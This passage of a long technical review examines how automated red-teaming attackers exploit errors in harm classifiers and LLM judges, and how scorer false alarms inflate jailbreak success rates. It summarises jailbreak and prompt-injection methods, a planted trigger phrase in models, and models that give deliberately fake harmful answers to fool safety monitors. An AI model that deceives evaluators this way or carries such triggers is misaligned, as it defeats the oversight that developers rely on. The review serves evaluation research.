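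The evidence that this attack found real falsehoods is weaker than the evidence that the other two attacks failed to. The 74% comes from the classifier itself, and the paper reports no human labels for the attack's output. Many of the printed examples are garbled, and some are not complete claims. The classifier's training data contained very little about politics, and Casper and colleagues conclude that the classifier had generalized to a new subject. But classifiers are more likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar subjects, so some of the 74% may be reward hacking too.

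An easier experiment targeted GPT-2 XL, a model without safety training, and used a toxicity classifier in place of human labelers. The classifier rated less than 1% of the model's ordinary sentences as toxic, compared with 31% of those written after the attack. The attackers had optimized against other classifiers trained on its labels, so its ratings were a partial check for hacking, though the other classifiers could have learned some of its mistakes.

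Casper and colleagues also observed mode collapse when they removed the bonus for varied prompts. In the search for false statements, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. In the toxicity experiment, the attacker wrote little besides the words "would" and "you", and none of the replies counted as toxic. The attackers that fooled the CREAK and ChatGPT classifiers were trained with the bonus, so rewarding variety did not prevent reward hacking.

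### Refusals that score as hate speech

In the search for false statements, the target at least wrote something strange. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker could earn a high reward even when the target did exactly what it should.

The attacker was a small GPT-2 model trained as a generative flow network, and the scorer in the main attacks on safety-trained models was Llama Guard. Another test, run to see how much the scorer mattered, used a hate-speech classifier instead and attacked Llama 2 chat 7B. Llama 2 refused all four prompts that the paper prints from this test.

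| What the prompt asked for | Hate-speech classifier's score for the exchange | Llama Guard's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to exterminate a group with an apparently invented name | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Ways to poison another such group | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Instructions for torturing a member of a third | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| A video featuring Nazis | 0.72 | 0.01 |

The classifier read the prompt and the reply together. It probably reacted to the hostile wording of the prompts, which the refusals partly repeated. When such a classifier is the scorer, an attacker can raise its reward just by writing hateful prompts, however the target replies. Training the target to refuse these prompts would achieve little, since it already refuses them.

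Scoring only the reply would not completely solve this problem. Hong and colleagues used a toxicity classifier that scored only the reply, and it still gave high scores to muddled refusals from the same model.

Lee and colleagues report that two other reinforcement learning attackers, including one based on Hong and colleagues' method, had the same problem with the hate-speech classifier, so the problem was not specific to their own training method. They print only four examples and don't say what share of the successes were false, but all four replies are clearly refusals.

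The hate-speech classifier remained the scorer for attacks on GPT-2 and Dolly, which lacked comparable safety training. These models often complied, so the classifier rewarded replies that really were hateful. It was usable with these weak targets even though it had been misleading with a strong one, as expected from the earlier arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues warn that giving the toxicity score much more weight relative to the penalty for unusual text would probably lead the attacker to "spurious modes" of the classifier, meaning prompts that score highly without being effective attacks. An ordinary language model tends to assign such prompts low probability, so the penalty discourages them. But it would do little to prevent the hateful prompts in the table, which are short and grammatical.

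A newer safety model can have similar weaknesses. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored replies with Qwen3Guard, which rates them as safe, controversial or unsafe. When these ratings were the only reward, the attacker's reward kept rising during training while its prompts gradually lost the meaning of the original requests. One request for a social security number became a prompt that contained only rules for formatting the answer.

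Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the safety model. Their measurements during training show the drift as it happened, rather than just the errors at the end. But these measurements track whether the prompts kept their original intent, and a prompt that loses it can still produce a different kind of harmful reply, so the results don't show how many of the rewarded replies were harmless.

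### When the scorer checks something simpler

A program's score doesn't depend on interpreting the tone of a refusal, but the output it checks for may be much easier to produce than the harm that output represents. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a 2026 study at the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes early experiments that used detectors from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, directly as the reward. The researchers trained separate attackers for three goals.

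| Goal | What the detector looked for | What could count as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Any code in the reply | A harmless script |
| Terminal control codes, which can change how a user's terminal behaves | The codes themselves | Codes that only format text |
| Leaking personal data through the web address of an image | An image address containing a variable | An address with a placeholder instead of real data |

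The malware attacker learned to simply ask for a script for security purposes. The target often replied with some code, which satisfied the detector even though the request was vague and the code might have been harmless. The researchers chose this check because whether code is malicious often depends on who runs it and why. For example, a script that deletes sensitive files may be normal for an administrator to run but harmful if anyone else runs it.

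Attackers also sometimes copied an example from their own instructions instead of inventing an attack. A copied example could still produce the unwanted output, so it wasn't necessarily a false alarm, but it earned a reward without finding anything new.

The final system trained one attacker on 15 goals at once. For each goal, a language model wrote five yes/no questions that an LLM judge used to decide whether the attack had succeeded. The attacks were more complex, with role-play and more specific instructions. The researchers found no significant examples of reward hacking.

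This suggests that a simple detector makes a poor reward, but the comparison doesn't isolate the detector's effect because the researchers changed the number of goals and the attacker's instructions along with the scorer. They also looked for reward hacking by reading examples and didn't report how often it occurred under either system.

Their success rates leave some room for doubt. On the training goals, judged with the yes/no questions, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, up from 34% before training. On six new goals, measured by garak detectors, its success rate rose only from 21% to 29%. The smaller increase doesn't prove reward hacking, because attacks on new goals are harder and some goal descriptions didn't match what the detectors tested for. But most of the measured improvement relies on LLM judges similar to those used in training.

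The detectors also missed real successes. The malware detector failed to recognize some Python code and had no patterns for PowerShell, a scripting language for Windows. If it supplied the reward, an attacker would learn to ask for code in languages that the detector recognized.

A reply that meets a judge's definition of harm may still be of little use to a criminal. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) designed replies that automated judges often flag but that have limited practical value. An attacker rewarded by such judges would have no reason to look for anything more dangerous.

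### Invalid attacks and credit for the wrong goal

In the examples so far, the scorer misjudged what the target wrote. An attacker can also earn an undeserved reward when the scorer judges the reply correctly but the attack breaks the rules of the test, or when the target fails in a way unrelated to the attacker's goal. Liu and colleagues' November 2026 study of a bank's guardrails examines both problems.

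One of the bank's tests checks a detector meant to find personal information, such as names and phone numbers. The attacker has to put a specified value into a text in a form the detector misses. If the attacker leaves the value out or changes one digit of a phone number, the detector may correctly find nothing, yet the result looks like a successful evasion. Liu and colleagues call this "invalid-content credit".

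The bank's system withholds the reward unless it finds the exact value in the attack. But this check can reject a valid attack that disguises the value with unusual characters. More flexible checks wrongly accept some attacks and wrongly reject others. On 800 examples written by the attacker, an earlier LLM check accepted 13.5% of the attacks that lacked the value and rejected 11% of those that contained it.

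Credit for the wrong goal occurs when the judge rewards an attack that makes the target break a different rule from the one under test. In an invented example from the study, the attacker's goal is to get a cake recipe from the target. The target instead reveals somebody's email address and phone number, and the judge counts this as a success. The developer would want to know about the leak, but it doesn't show that the target gives out recipes. Rewarding it also teaches the attacker to pursue leaks when the goal is something else.

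To find real cases, Liu and colleagues searched the records of Opus 4.8, the Anthropic model that served as the judge. They selected successes where the judge's written explanation suggested that the bad behavior might not match the goal. One of them then read the goal, the success criterion and the target's reply. In all 274 cases, the target had not done what the goal required.

The researchers gave the same 274 cases to TypeSafe Jev, a commercial model designed to make decisions instead of writing text. It rejected 223 of them (81%) and repeated the judge's mistake on the other 51. Strictness alone doesn't explain this result, although a scorer could do well on this test by rejecting almost everything. Jev was stricter than Opus in general, rejecting about a third of all the successes that Opus had credited in the wider records, but it rejected the known mistakes much more often.

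These figures don't show how often Opus gives credit for the wrong goal. The researchers chose the 274 cases because they looked suspicious, and only one person reviewed them. The study also didn't measure the effect on training. Liu and colleagues point out that a grading error doesn't prove that the attacker learned to exploit it, and these errors could have been equally common with an untrained attacker.

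They describe how the errors could build up. Their system generates its own goals, and a goal that earns rewards by mistake may come up again. They suggest choosing goals with this in mind but have not tested the idea.

Faults in the testing system can produce false successes too. If a guardrail is unavailable and lets every reply through, an attack may appear to have beaten it. Liu and colleagues discard attacks when the reply is empty or the judge's output is unreadable, so the attacker doesn't learn from them.

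OpenAI had similar problems with a much larger attacker. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained the attacker mainly to write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. A real criminal might control one web page but not the agent's search tool. During training, the attacker can cheat by changing parts of the test that a real criminal couldn't reach, so attacks that do this get no reward.

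When attackers try to get harmful answers in conversation, Wallace and colleagues also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a simple change, such as a translation. The reply would look harmful without giving the user anything new. They don't report how often attackers tried this. They treat mode collapse as a separate problem, which they reduced by training against many targets instead of one.

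*Learning to Attack and Defend* gives almost no reward for off-topic prompts, as well as off-topic replies, because an attacker could otherwise drift towards easier goals. Its score for replies still leaves an opening, however. With grades from 0 to 10 for matching the goal ($a$), harmful content ($c$) and detail ($d$), the score is

$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

A reply with full marks for matching the goal and for detail but zero for harm would earn 0.5, half the maximum. A harmless reply shouldn't normally match a harmful goal so well, but the attacker can still earn a substantial reward if the judge gives a high $a$ to a long, harmless answer on the right subject.

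### Reward models in the strict sense

The scorers in these experiments were harm classifiers, LLM judges and programs. A reward model trained on comparisons can also produce false alarms because its scores may not be comparable across prompts.

Suppose the target refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, for a reward of 2, and gives a harmful answer the other 5% of the time, for a reward of −3. The average reward is 1.75. Suppose also that the target responds to a garbled question by asking what the user means, and that this earns −1 because the reward model gives low scores to every reply to garbled questions. An attacker that seeks low rewards will learn to write garbled questions, even though the target handles them well and sometimes fails on the dangerous request.

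Direct experiments on this are scarcer. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to attack reward models, including with text that isn't in any human language. But that attack searches for bad replies that score too high, whereas a red-teaming attacker benefits from good replies that score too low.

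## How far do scorer errors inflate reported success rates?

False alarms can inflate a success rate even when no attacker has learned to cause them. Many studies make several attempts at each harmful request and count the request as a success if the scorer flags any of the replies. Each extra attempt is another chance for the scorer to raise a false alarm, as well as for the target to fail.

### Repeated attempts

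Suppose a scorer wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable replies, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm among $K$ acceptable replies is then

$$1-(1-f)^K$$

| Attempts per request | False success if $f$ = 1% | False success if $f$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With 500 attempts per request and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a target that never misbehaved would appear to fail on nearly every request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the 50-attempt case to argue that a judge tested on single replies also needs to be tested on the whole procedure of picking the best of many replies.

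The formula overstates how many requests show a false success if the scorer's mistakes cluster on certain requests. Suppose the 1% average error rate comes entirely from a tenth of the requests, where the scorer flags 10% of acceptable replies. After 500 attempts per request, about 10% of requests would show a false success, instead of the 99% the formula gives.

Repeated attempts also uncover real failures. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B chat, 100 times each, without disguising them. After one attempt per request, none of their three scorers had counted a success. The table shows the share of requests with at least one success after 100 attempts.

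| How the researchers decided | Requests with a success |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preference comparisons | 80% |
| LLM judge (Qwen3 30B) with detailed grading instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

The target was less safe than a single refusal suggested. But searching for refusal phrases gave a success rate more than double the 42% found by reading the replies, and some of the replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. The classifier, the closest of the three scorers to a reward model in the strict sense, gave a rate nearly double the 42%. That figure is only a rough standard because it rests on one person's judgment.

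The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. On another model, Vicuna 7B, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, against 32% for one that hides the request in a science-fiction story. But the rewriting attack could get up to 25 replies per request, and the story attack only one. When both could get up to five, the story attack succeeded on 66% of requests and the rewriting attack on 16%. The rewriting attack also ran only one search in that comparison, down from five separate searches, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

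### When real failures are rare

When harmful replies are rare, a scorer used as a filter raises mostly false alarms, and these also inflate the measured failure rate. Suppose a scorer with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate is run on 100,000 replies, 100 of them real failures. It flags 90 of the failures and 999 of the acceptable replies, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

| Real failures | Measured failure rate | Flagged replies that are real failures |
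|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 99% |

The same scorer overstates the failure rate elevenfold in the first row and understates it in the last. Its false positives and false negatives cancel when about 9% of replies are real failures. Scorer errors therefore inflate results most for well-defended targets, which rarely fail.

Counting successes per request widens the gap between the true and reported rates in the first row. With 500 independent attempts at each request, the target would actually fail at least once on 39% of requests, but the reported rate would be 99.6%.

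You can't tell from a judge's accuracy how much it will distort a comparison either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two systems that both fail on half of the attacks. The judge is 80% accurate on each system. On the first, it has 76% recall and a 16% false-alarm rate, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. On the second, it has 90% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate, so the measured rate is 60%. A developer would wrongly conclude that the first system was safer.

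### Correcting for precision and recall

The simplest correction multiplies the measured rate by the scorer's precision, which removes the false alarms. What remains is the share of replies that are real failures and that the scorer flagged. Dividing by recall then adds back the failures it missed:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{measured rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Many corrected figures stop after the first step, which can only lower the reported rate. Data in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) show how much this can leave out. Gao compared a harm classifier and three small LLM judges with human labels on 596 replies from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. People had labeled about 45% of the replies harmful. The measured and corrected rates below follow from the paper's precision and recall figures.

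| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Measured rate | After correcting for precision only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

Correcting for precision removes nearly all of the error in the classifier's estimate, but it moves the LLM judges' estimates further from the truth because they miss far more harmful replies than they wrongly flag. Gao did not tune the judges' instructions, so better wording might have raised their recall. Also dividing by recall would bring all four estimates back to 45%, but only because precision and recall were measured on the same replies.

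Applying a precision figure from one dataset to another is risky, because precision depends on how common real failures are. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the acceptable replies in Gao's data. If it made errors at the same rates on a target that fails only 1% of the time, it would report a failure rate of about 17%. Multiplying by the published precision of 84% would reduce this to 14%, still fourteen times the true rate, because precision on that target would be only about 6%. Plain refusals are probably less likely to cause false alarms than the replies Gao used, so the real error might be smaller.

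### A test on replies that one judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the largest of these studies to compare judges with people on attacked models. The researchers used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, four target models (Gemma 3 1B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B), and five attacks that differ in how much they use a judge's feedback.

| Attack | How it works | Use of a judge, as the researchers classify it |
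|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the unchanged request repeatedly | None |
| GCG | Uses gradients to find a suffix that makes the target start to comply | None |
| PAIR | A second model keeps rewriting the prompt | None |
| Best-of-N | Tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of the request | Picks the reply that looks most harmful |
| GCG-REINFORCE | Adds a judge's score to GCG's objective | Guides the search directly |

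PAIR is in the wrong group. According to its paper, PAIR rewrites prompts in response to feedback from a safety judge, so it is a poor example of an attack that ignores the judge.

A fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge, introduced in 2024, scored every reply from 0 to 1. People then labeled only the replies that scored above 0.5, using a five-point scale from clear refusal to full compliance. The researchers counted 3 or higher as harmful. They labeled 2,370 replies themselves and paid contractors to label another 4,272. They checked 90 of the contractors' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

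Those two groups add up to 6,642 labels, the total the paper gives in most places, although it also mentions 6,442. It reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the set and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the percentages are evidently swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper also describes the number of replies as falling with each step from harmless to harmful, which supports this reading. So by the human labels, almost four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms.

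The researchers next tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of attack and target, so random guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of directly prompted replies for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. The other judges did little better overall.

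Changing the threshold did not help much. A useful judge should usually score a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge did so between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

### What the selection does to the results

Labeling only the replies that StrongREJECT flagged saved a lot of work, since most attempts end in an obvious refusal. But it also removed the easiest replies to judge. The other four judges were therefore tested on distinguishing StrongREJECT's correct flags from its mistakes, which is much harder than distinguishing refusals from harmful answers.

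A judge can have near-chance accuracy on the replies StrongREJECT flags and still have high accuracy overall. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 replies are refusals that every judge recognizes, and that StrongREJECT flags the other 1,000, of which 220 are really harmful. A second judge that guesses at random on those 1,000 would still be right on about 95% of all the replies. But it would flag about 500, and only about 110 of those flags would be correct, so its high overall accuracy doesn't make the success rate it reports trustworthy.

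The selection also prevents the study from estimating StrongREJECT's recall, because nobody labeled the replies that scored below 0.5. The study can estimate the judge's precision, so its corrected success rates account for false positives but not for successful attacks that StrongREJECT missed.

Multiplying success rates by the judge's precision changed the ranking of the attacks. On Gemma 3 1B, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so the judge has far more chances to raise a false alarm than it does with the other attacks, even though Best-of-N doesn't train on the judge's mistakes.

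However, multiplying a success rate per request by the precision for single replies can overcorrect. If 22% of flagged replies are real failures, a request with one flagged reply has a 22% chance of a real success. With ten flagged replies and independent errors, the chance of at least one real success is 92%. For this reason, the researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request. The replies need to differ, because ten copies of the same false alarm would add no evidence.

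The share of labeled replies that people rated harmful stayed roughly flat from early to late in the attack's optimization, and the judges' scores did not rise consistently either. The researchers first suggest that attacks may be optimizing for a judge's errors. In their appendix, they concede that selection helps explain the result, because every labeled reply had already passed the StrongREJECT threshold. An attack might raise the share of flagged replies from 1% to 50%, producing many more real failures, without changing the proportion of flags that are correct. The flat share is therefore stronger evidence that optimization doesn't make the judge's flags more reliable than it is evidence that optimization doesn't break the target.

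### Judges that are wrong together

Across the 100 requests, higher agreement among the judges did not reliably mean higher accuracy. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. The researchers measured agreement as $1-H(p)$, where $p$ is the share of judges that call a reply harmful and $H$ is the entropy in bits. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split 0.19 and an even split 0.

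The judges also tended to get the same replies wrong. Three of them had an accuracy of 51–59% overall, but only 17–30% on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. If the errors had been independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same. Mistakes in the human labels could account for part of the drop, since a wrong label makes every correct judge look wrong.

The researchers built a test set called JudgeStressTest from 971 replies that at most one judge got right. They found that keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. But they chose those requests using the same judges' accuracy, and a test limited to easily judged harms leaves out the ones a red team most needs help judging.

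### Attacks that produce nothing useful

Some success rates are inflated because of how success is defined. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack on GPT-4 that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43%. The published example appeared to begin instructions for making a bomb, but the full replies they got were mostly vague or incoherent, with no usable information about explosives.

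Their StrongREJECT judge therefore gives no credit merely for avoiding a refusal. An LLM decides whether the target refused and rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Five contractors rated replies from four target models under 17 attacks. The researchers compared the median rating for each of 1,361 replies with the scores of nine automatic graders. Success is scored from 0 to 1, and a positive number in the table means that a grader overstated it on average.

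| Grader | Average score minus human score |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the reply is | +0.21 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT with written instructions | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | −0.02 |
| OpenAI moderation service | −0.16 |

Souly and colleagues also found a reason for the bias. They applied 37 attacks to requests sent to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, so any drop in the quality of its answers had to come from the attack. The attacks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary multiple-choice questions. A grader that checks only for refusals therefore tends to overrate the attacks that most reduce the target's ability to give useful answers.

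The problem persists with newer graders. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into four less common languages and sent them to three models. A search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of cases as successes, the classifier trained on preferences counted 62.7%, and Qwen3 with the StrongREJECT instructions counted 2.7%. They read 50 of Vicuna's replies, and 31 had only translated the request back into English. But the classifier was stricter than Qwen3 on the science-fiction attack, where it counted no successes and Qwen3 counted 37.3%.

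Whether a reply with no useful content is a false positive depends on what the success rate is meant to show. Garbled bomb instructions show that an attack got past the target's refusal training, even though they don't help anyone build a bomb. Harassment is different because the text itself can be harmful.

A good fake can still fool a grader that looks for specific and convincing answers. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some advanced models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is deliberately wrong or harmless in practice. These replies fooled every output-based monitor they tested. The tendency to give such replies varied unpredictably, even within a model family, but more capable models wrote better fakes.

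Reading these replies may not be enough to catch them, because the reader has to know whether the instructions would work. Panfilov and colleagues could detect the dishonesty from the models' internal activations, but this requires access to the model. Human labelers can make the same mistake as the monitors. In the Coin Flip study, they judged whether the target was trying to comply, not whether its instructions were correct, so a convincing fake would count as harmful even after the correction for precision.

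### Why do other studies find high agreement?

Several studies report that automatic judges agree well with people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled replies. StrongREJECT agreed with people on 89.5% of the first set and 93.0% of the second. The best judge, JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions before grading the reply, reached 92.3% and 95.2%.

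Easy refusals don't fully explain the contrast with the Coin Flip study. Mu's second set contains no refusals, and only 73 of its 330 replies (22%) are successful attacks, almost the same share as among the Coin Flip labels. The weaker JailbreakBench judge had 85.5% accuracy on that set but only 64.7% precision. It would overstate the success rate modestly, reporting about 26% instead of 22%.

The more important difference is how the harmless replies entered each set. In Mu's second set, they are replies in which the target did not openly refuse. In the Coin Flip data, every harmless reply had already been misclassified as harmful by one judge, often after a search with thousands of attempts. If 0.3% of replies were real failures, a judge with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would agree with people about 99% of the time, but only about 21% of the replies it flagged would be real failures.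 StrongREJECT's poor precision in one study is therefore compatible with its good agreement in another.

That arithmetic doesn't explain why the other four judges did so badly on the same replies. If their errors were independent of StrongREJECT's, judges of that quality would have rejected most of its false alarms. Either the four share many of its mistakes, or the people labeling the replies distinguished partial compliance from indirect refusal differently than the judges did.

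High agreement with human labels can also hide errors that make a target look safer than it is. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a combination of three automatic evaluators against human labels on 600 replies and found 89.0% agreement. The evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. These figures imply a true success rate of about 41% in the sample and a reported rate of about 33%. The evaluators missed 33% of the successes in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity, so a target equally weak in both would appear safer in biology.

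## Can the search be aimed at the reward model's own mistakes?

An attacker rewarded for low scores passes over every bad reply that the reward model overrates. To find those replies, the search has to reverse its objective and look for a high score from the reward model together with a bad rating from some second standard. In the simplest form, it looks for a prompt $x$ and two replies such that

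$$r(x, y_{\text{bad}}) > r(x, y_{\text{good}})$$

Both replies answer the same prompt, so it doesn't matter whether the reward model's scores are comparable across prompts.

The reward model can't supply the labels "good" and "bad", because the search is testing its judgment. The labels have to come from a person, an LLM judge, another reward model, or knowledge of how the replies were produced. The search can find a mistake only where the reward model disagrees with the labels, and in some of those cases the label will be wrong instead.

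A developer with a better standard may still be unable to replace the reward model with it. Training a policy can require millions of scores, and a good judge may be too expensive to run that many times. Calls to Claude were the main cost for Wang and colleagues, even though they tested only one reward model. Some standards also work only on replies written for the test. Someone who instructs a model to write a harmful answer can usually assume that the result is harmful, but can't use that assumption to classify another model's replies.

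### ARES: testing the policy and the reward model together

*ARES* tests both models on the same prompts and then repairs both. Each attempt has four steps:

1. A language model called the Safety Mentor combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a prompt. The persona might be a researcher, for example, and the tactic might be to present the request as a case study.
2. The Safety Mentor also writes a harmful reply and a safe reply to the prompt. ShieldGemma, a harm classifier, screens the prompts, and the program keeps only those that it classifies as harmful.
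3. The reward model scores the two prepared replies.
4. The target model writes its own reply, which an LLM judge grades from 0 (a complete refusal) to 5 (extremely harmful).

The results fall into four groups.

| | Target's reply is safe | Target's reply is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model scores correctly** | No failure | Type B: only the policy errs |
| **Reward model overrates harm** | Type A: only the reward model errs | Type C: both err |

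An ordinary search that uses this reward model as the scorer would find type B failures and tend to miss type C. It would also miss type A, because the target hasn't misbehaved, but later training against the reward model could turn a type A failure into type C.

Liang and colleagues define type C as a case in which the reward model gives a high score to the target's own harmful reply. But the test they describe for the reward model uses the Safety Mentor's harmful reply. A reward model could overrate the Safety Mentor's reply and still give the target's reply a low score, so some type C failures may not strictly be shared misses.

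For the first 500 rounds, the program picks components at random. After that, it favors those that have exposed failures. It first picks a category, such as deception, and then a specific component within it. After a successful attack, the component's weight $w$ becomes

$$w' = \min\left\{w\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5} + 0.2\,\min\left\{\frac{s_{\text{rm}}}{40},\,1\right\}\right),\ 0.15\right\}$$

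where $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's grade and $s_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score. If the judge gives a 5, the weight rises by 20% when the reward model's score is 0 and by 40% when it is 40 or more. A high score from the reward model therefore makes the search more likely to return to the same area, whereas in an ordinary search it would have the opposite effect. The cap of 0.15 keeps one component from dominating. The program also raises the weight of the whole category, so that the search tries related components.

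### Repairing the reward model first

Liang and colleagues repair the reward model first. They fine-tune it on comparisons from type A and type C failures, mixed with general data on helpfulness and on harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They then train the policy against the repaired reward model, using the prompts from type B and type C failures and the same kinds of general data. If they trained the policy first, its training would reward the harmful replies that the reward model still overrated.

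The main experiment used a target with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. The search collected 4,000 samples in nine hours, and 63.5% of its attempts exposed a failure. Liang and colleagues don't break this figure down by type of failure, so it's unclear how often the two models failed together.

The table shows the share of harmful requests for which the judge rated the target's reply completely safe, and the share of harmless requests that the target refused.

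| Training | HarmBench, safe | StrongREJECT, safe | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 75% | 79% | 7% |
| General safety data, both models (10,800 comparisons) | 88% | 94% | 9% |
| ARES data, policy only (3,000 prompts) | 86% | 94% | 9% |
| ARES data, both models (4,000 samples) | 95% | 97% | 10% |

The last two rows suggest that repairing the reward model helped, although they also differ in the amount of data. Repairing both models with only 2,000 samples still gave 91% on HarmBench, above the 86% from repairing the policy alone with 3,000, which makes the amount of data a less likely explanation.

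There is also evidence from RewardBench, which doesn't depend on the judge because it tests reward models on pairs of replies with fixed labels. On its hardest safety questions, the repaired reward model chose the right reply 94.8% of the time, up from 78.7%. Its accuracy on harmless requests that only sound dangerous fell slightly, from 95.2% to 93.4%.

### What the fall to 4.3% measures

Liang and colleagues then ran the search again on the repaired system, and the discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The same judge graded the target's replies both times. If it fails to recognize some kind of harm, it scores replies containing that harm as safe both before and after the repair, so the 4.3% doesn't measure how many of them remain.

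To check the judge, three security researchers labeled 100 replies from the first search. They agreed with all of its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with 98% of the "safe" labels and 97% of the "unsafe" ones. This is good evidence that the judge, by its own rules, rarely labeled a safe reply "unsafe". It also probably did not often miss unsafe replies to this kind of prompt, because the replies it graded 0 were explicit refusals.

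But 100 replies are too few to rule out a miss rate that would matter after the repair. If the judge had labeled 40 of them safe, finding no mistakes among those 40 would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%. In the second search, the judge passed at least 95.7% of the target's replies. If 7% of those were harmful, the unflagged failures would make up 6.7% of all attempts, more than the 4.3% that the search reported. The researchers also used the judge's own rules, so they wouldn't have counted harms that those rules leave out.

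In the experiment, the target, the Safety Mentor, the judge and the reward model were all based on Qwen models, so a harm that Qwen models tend to overlook could be missed at every step. The agreement with DeepSeek makes this less of a concern, as does a second run in which a Safety Mentor based on a Mistral model gave similar results. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's abilities limit what ARES can find.

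Another limit is that ARES discards any prompt the ShieldGemma classifier labels harmless, so it rarely tests how the target and reward model handle ordinary questions. It would probably miss the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, for example, because those users weren't asking for anything harmful.

### Replies labeled in advance

One way to avoid a judge is to decide which reply is harmful before the search begins. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does this with a system called ReMiss. For each request, ReMiss takes a harmful reply from a dataset and uses the target's normal reply to the plain request as the harmless one. It then searches for text that, when added to the request, makes the harmful reply score higher.

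Developers rarely publish the reward models that they use in training, so ReMiss infers the scores from the policy. To do this, Xie and colleagues reverse the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. They treat the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much more likely training made a reply, as an "implicit reward". The gap between the two replies is

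$$\text{ReGap} = \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}$$

If training made a refusal 50 times as likely and a harmful answer a tenth as likely, the gap is $\log 500$, or about 6.2. If some added text changes these factors to 2 and 3, the gap falls to $\log(2/3)$, or about −0.4, and the reward counts as misspecified.

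Xie and colleagues first tried the measure on five models with a planted trigger phrase that made them comply with harmful requests. The gap was negative on about 20% of prompts without the trigger and nearly 99% with it. This result follows partly from the test's design, because the model itself had written the harmful replies with the trigger present, so they were bound to be likely when the trigger appeared again.

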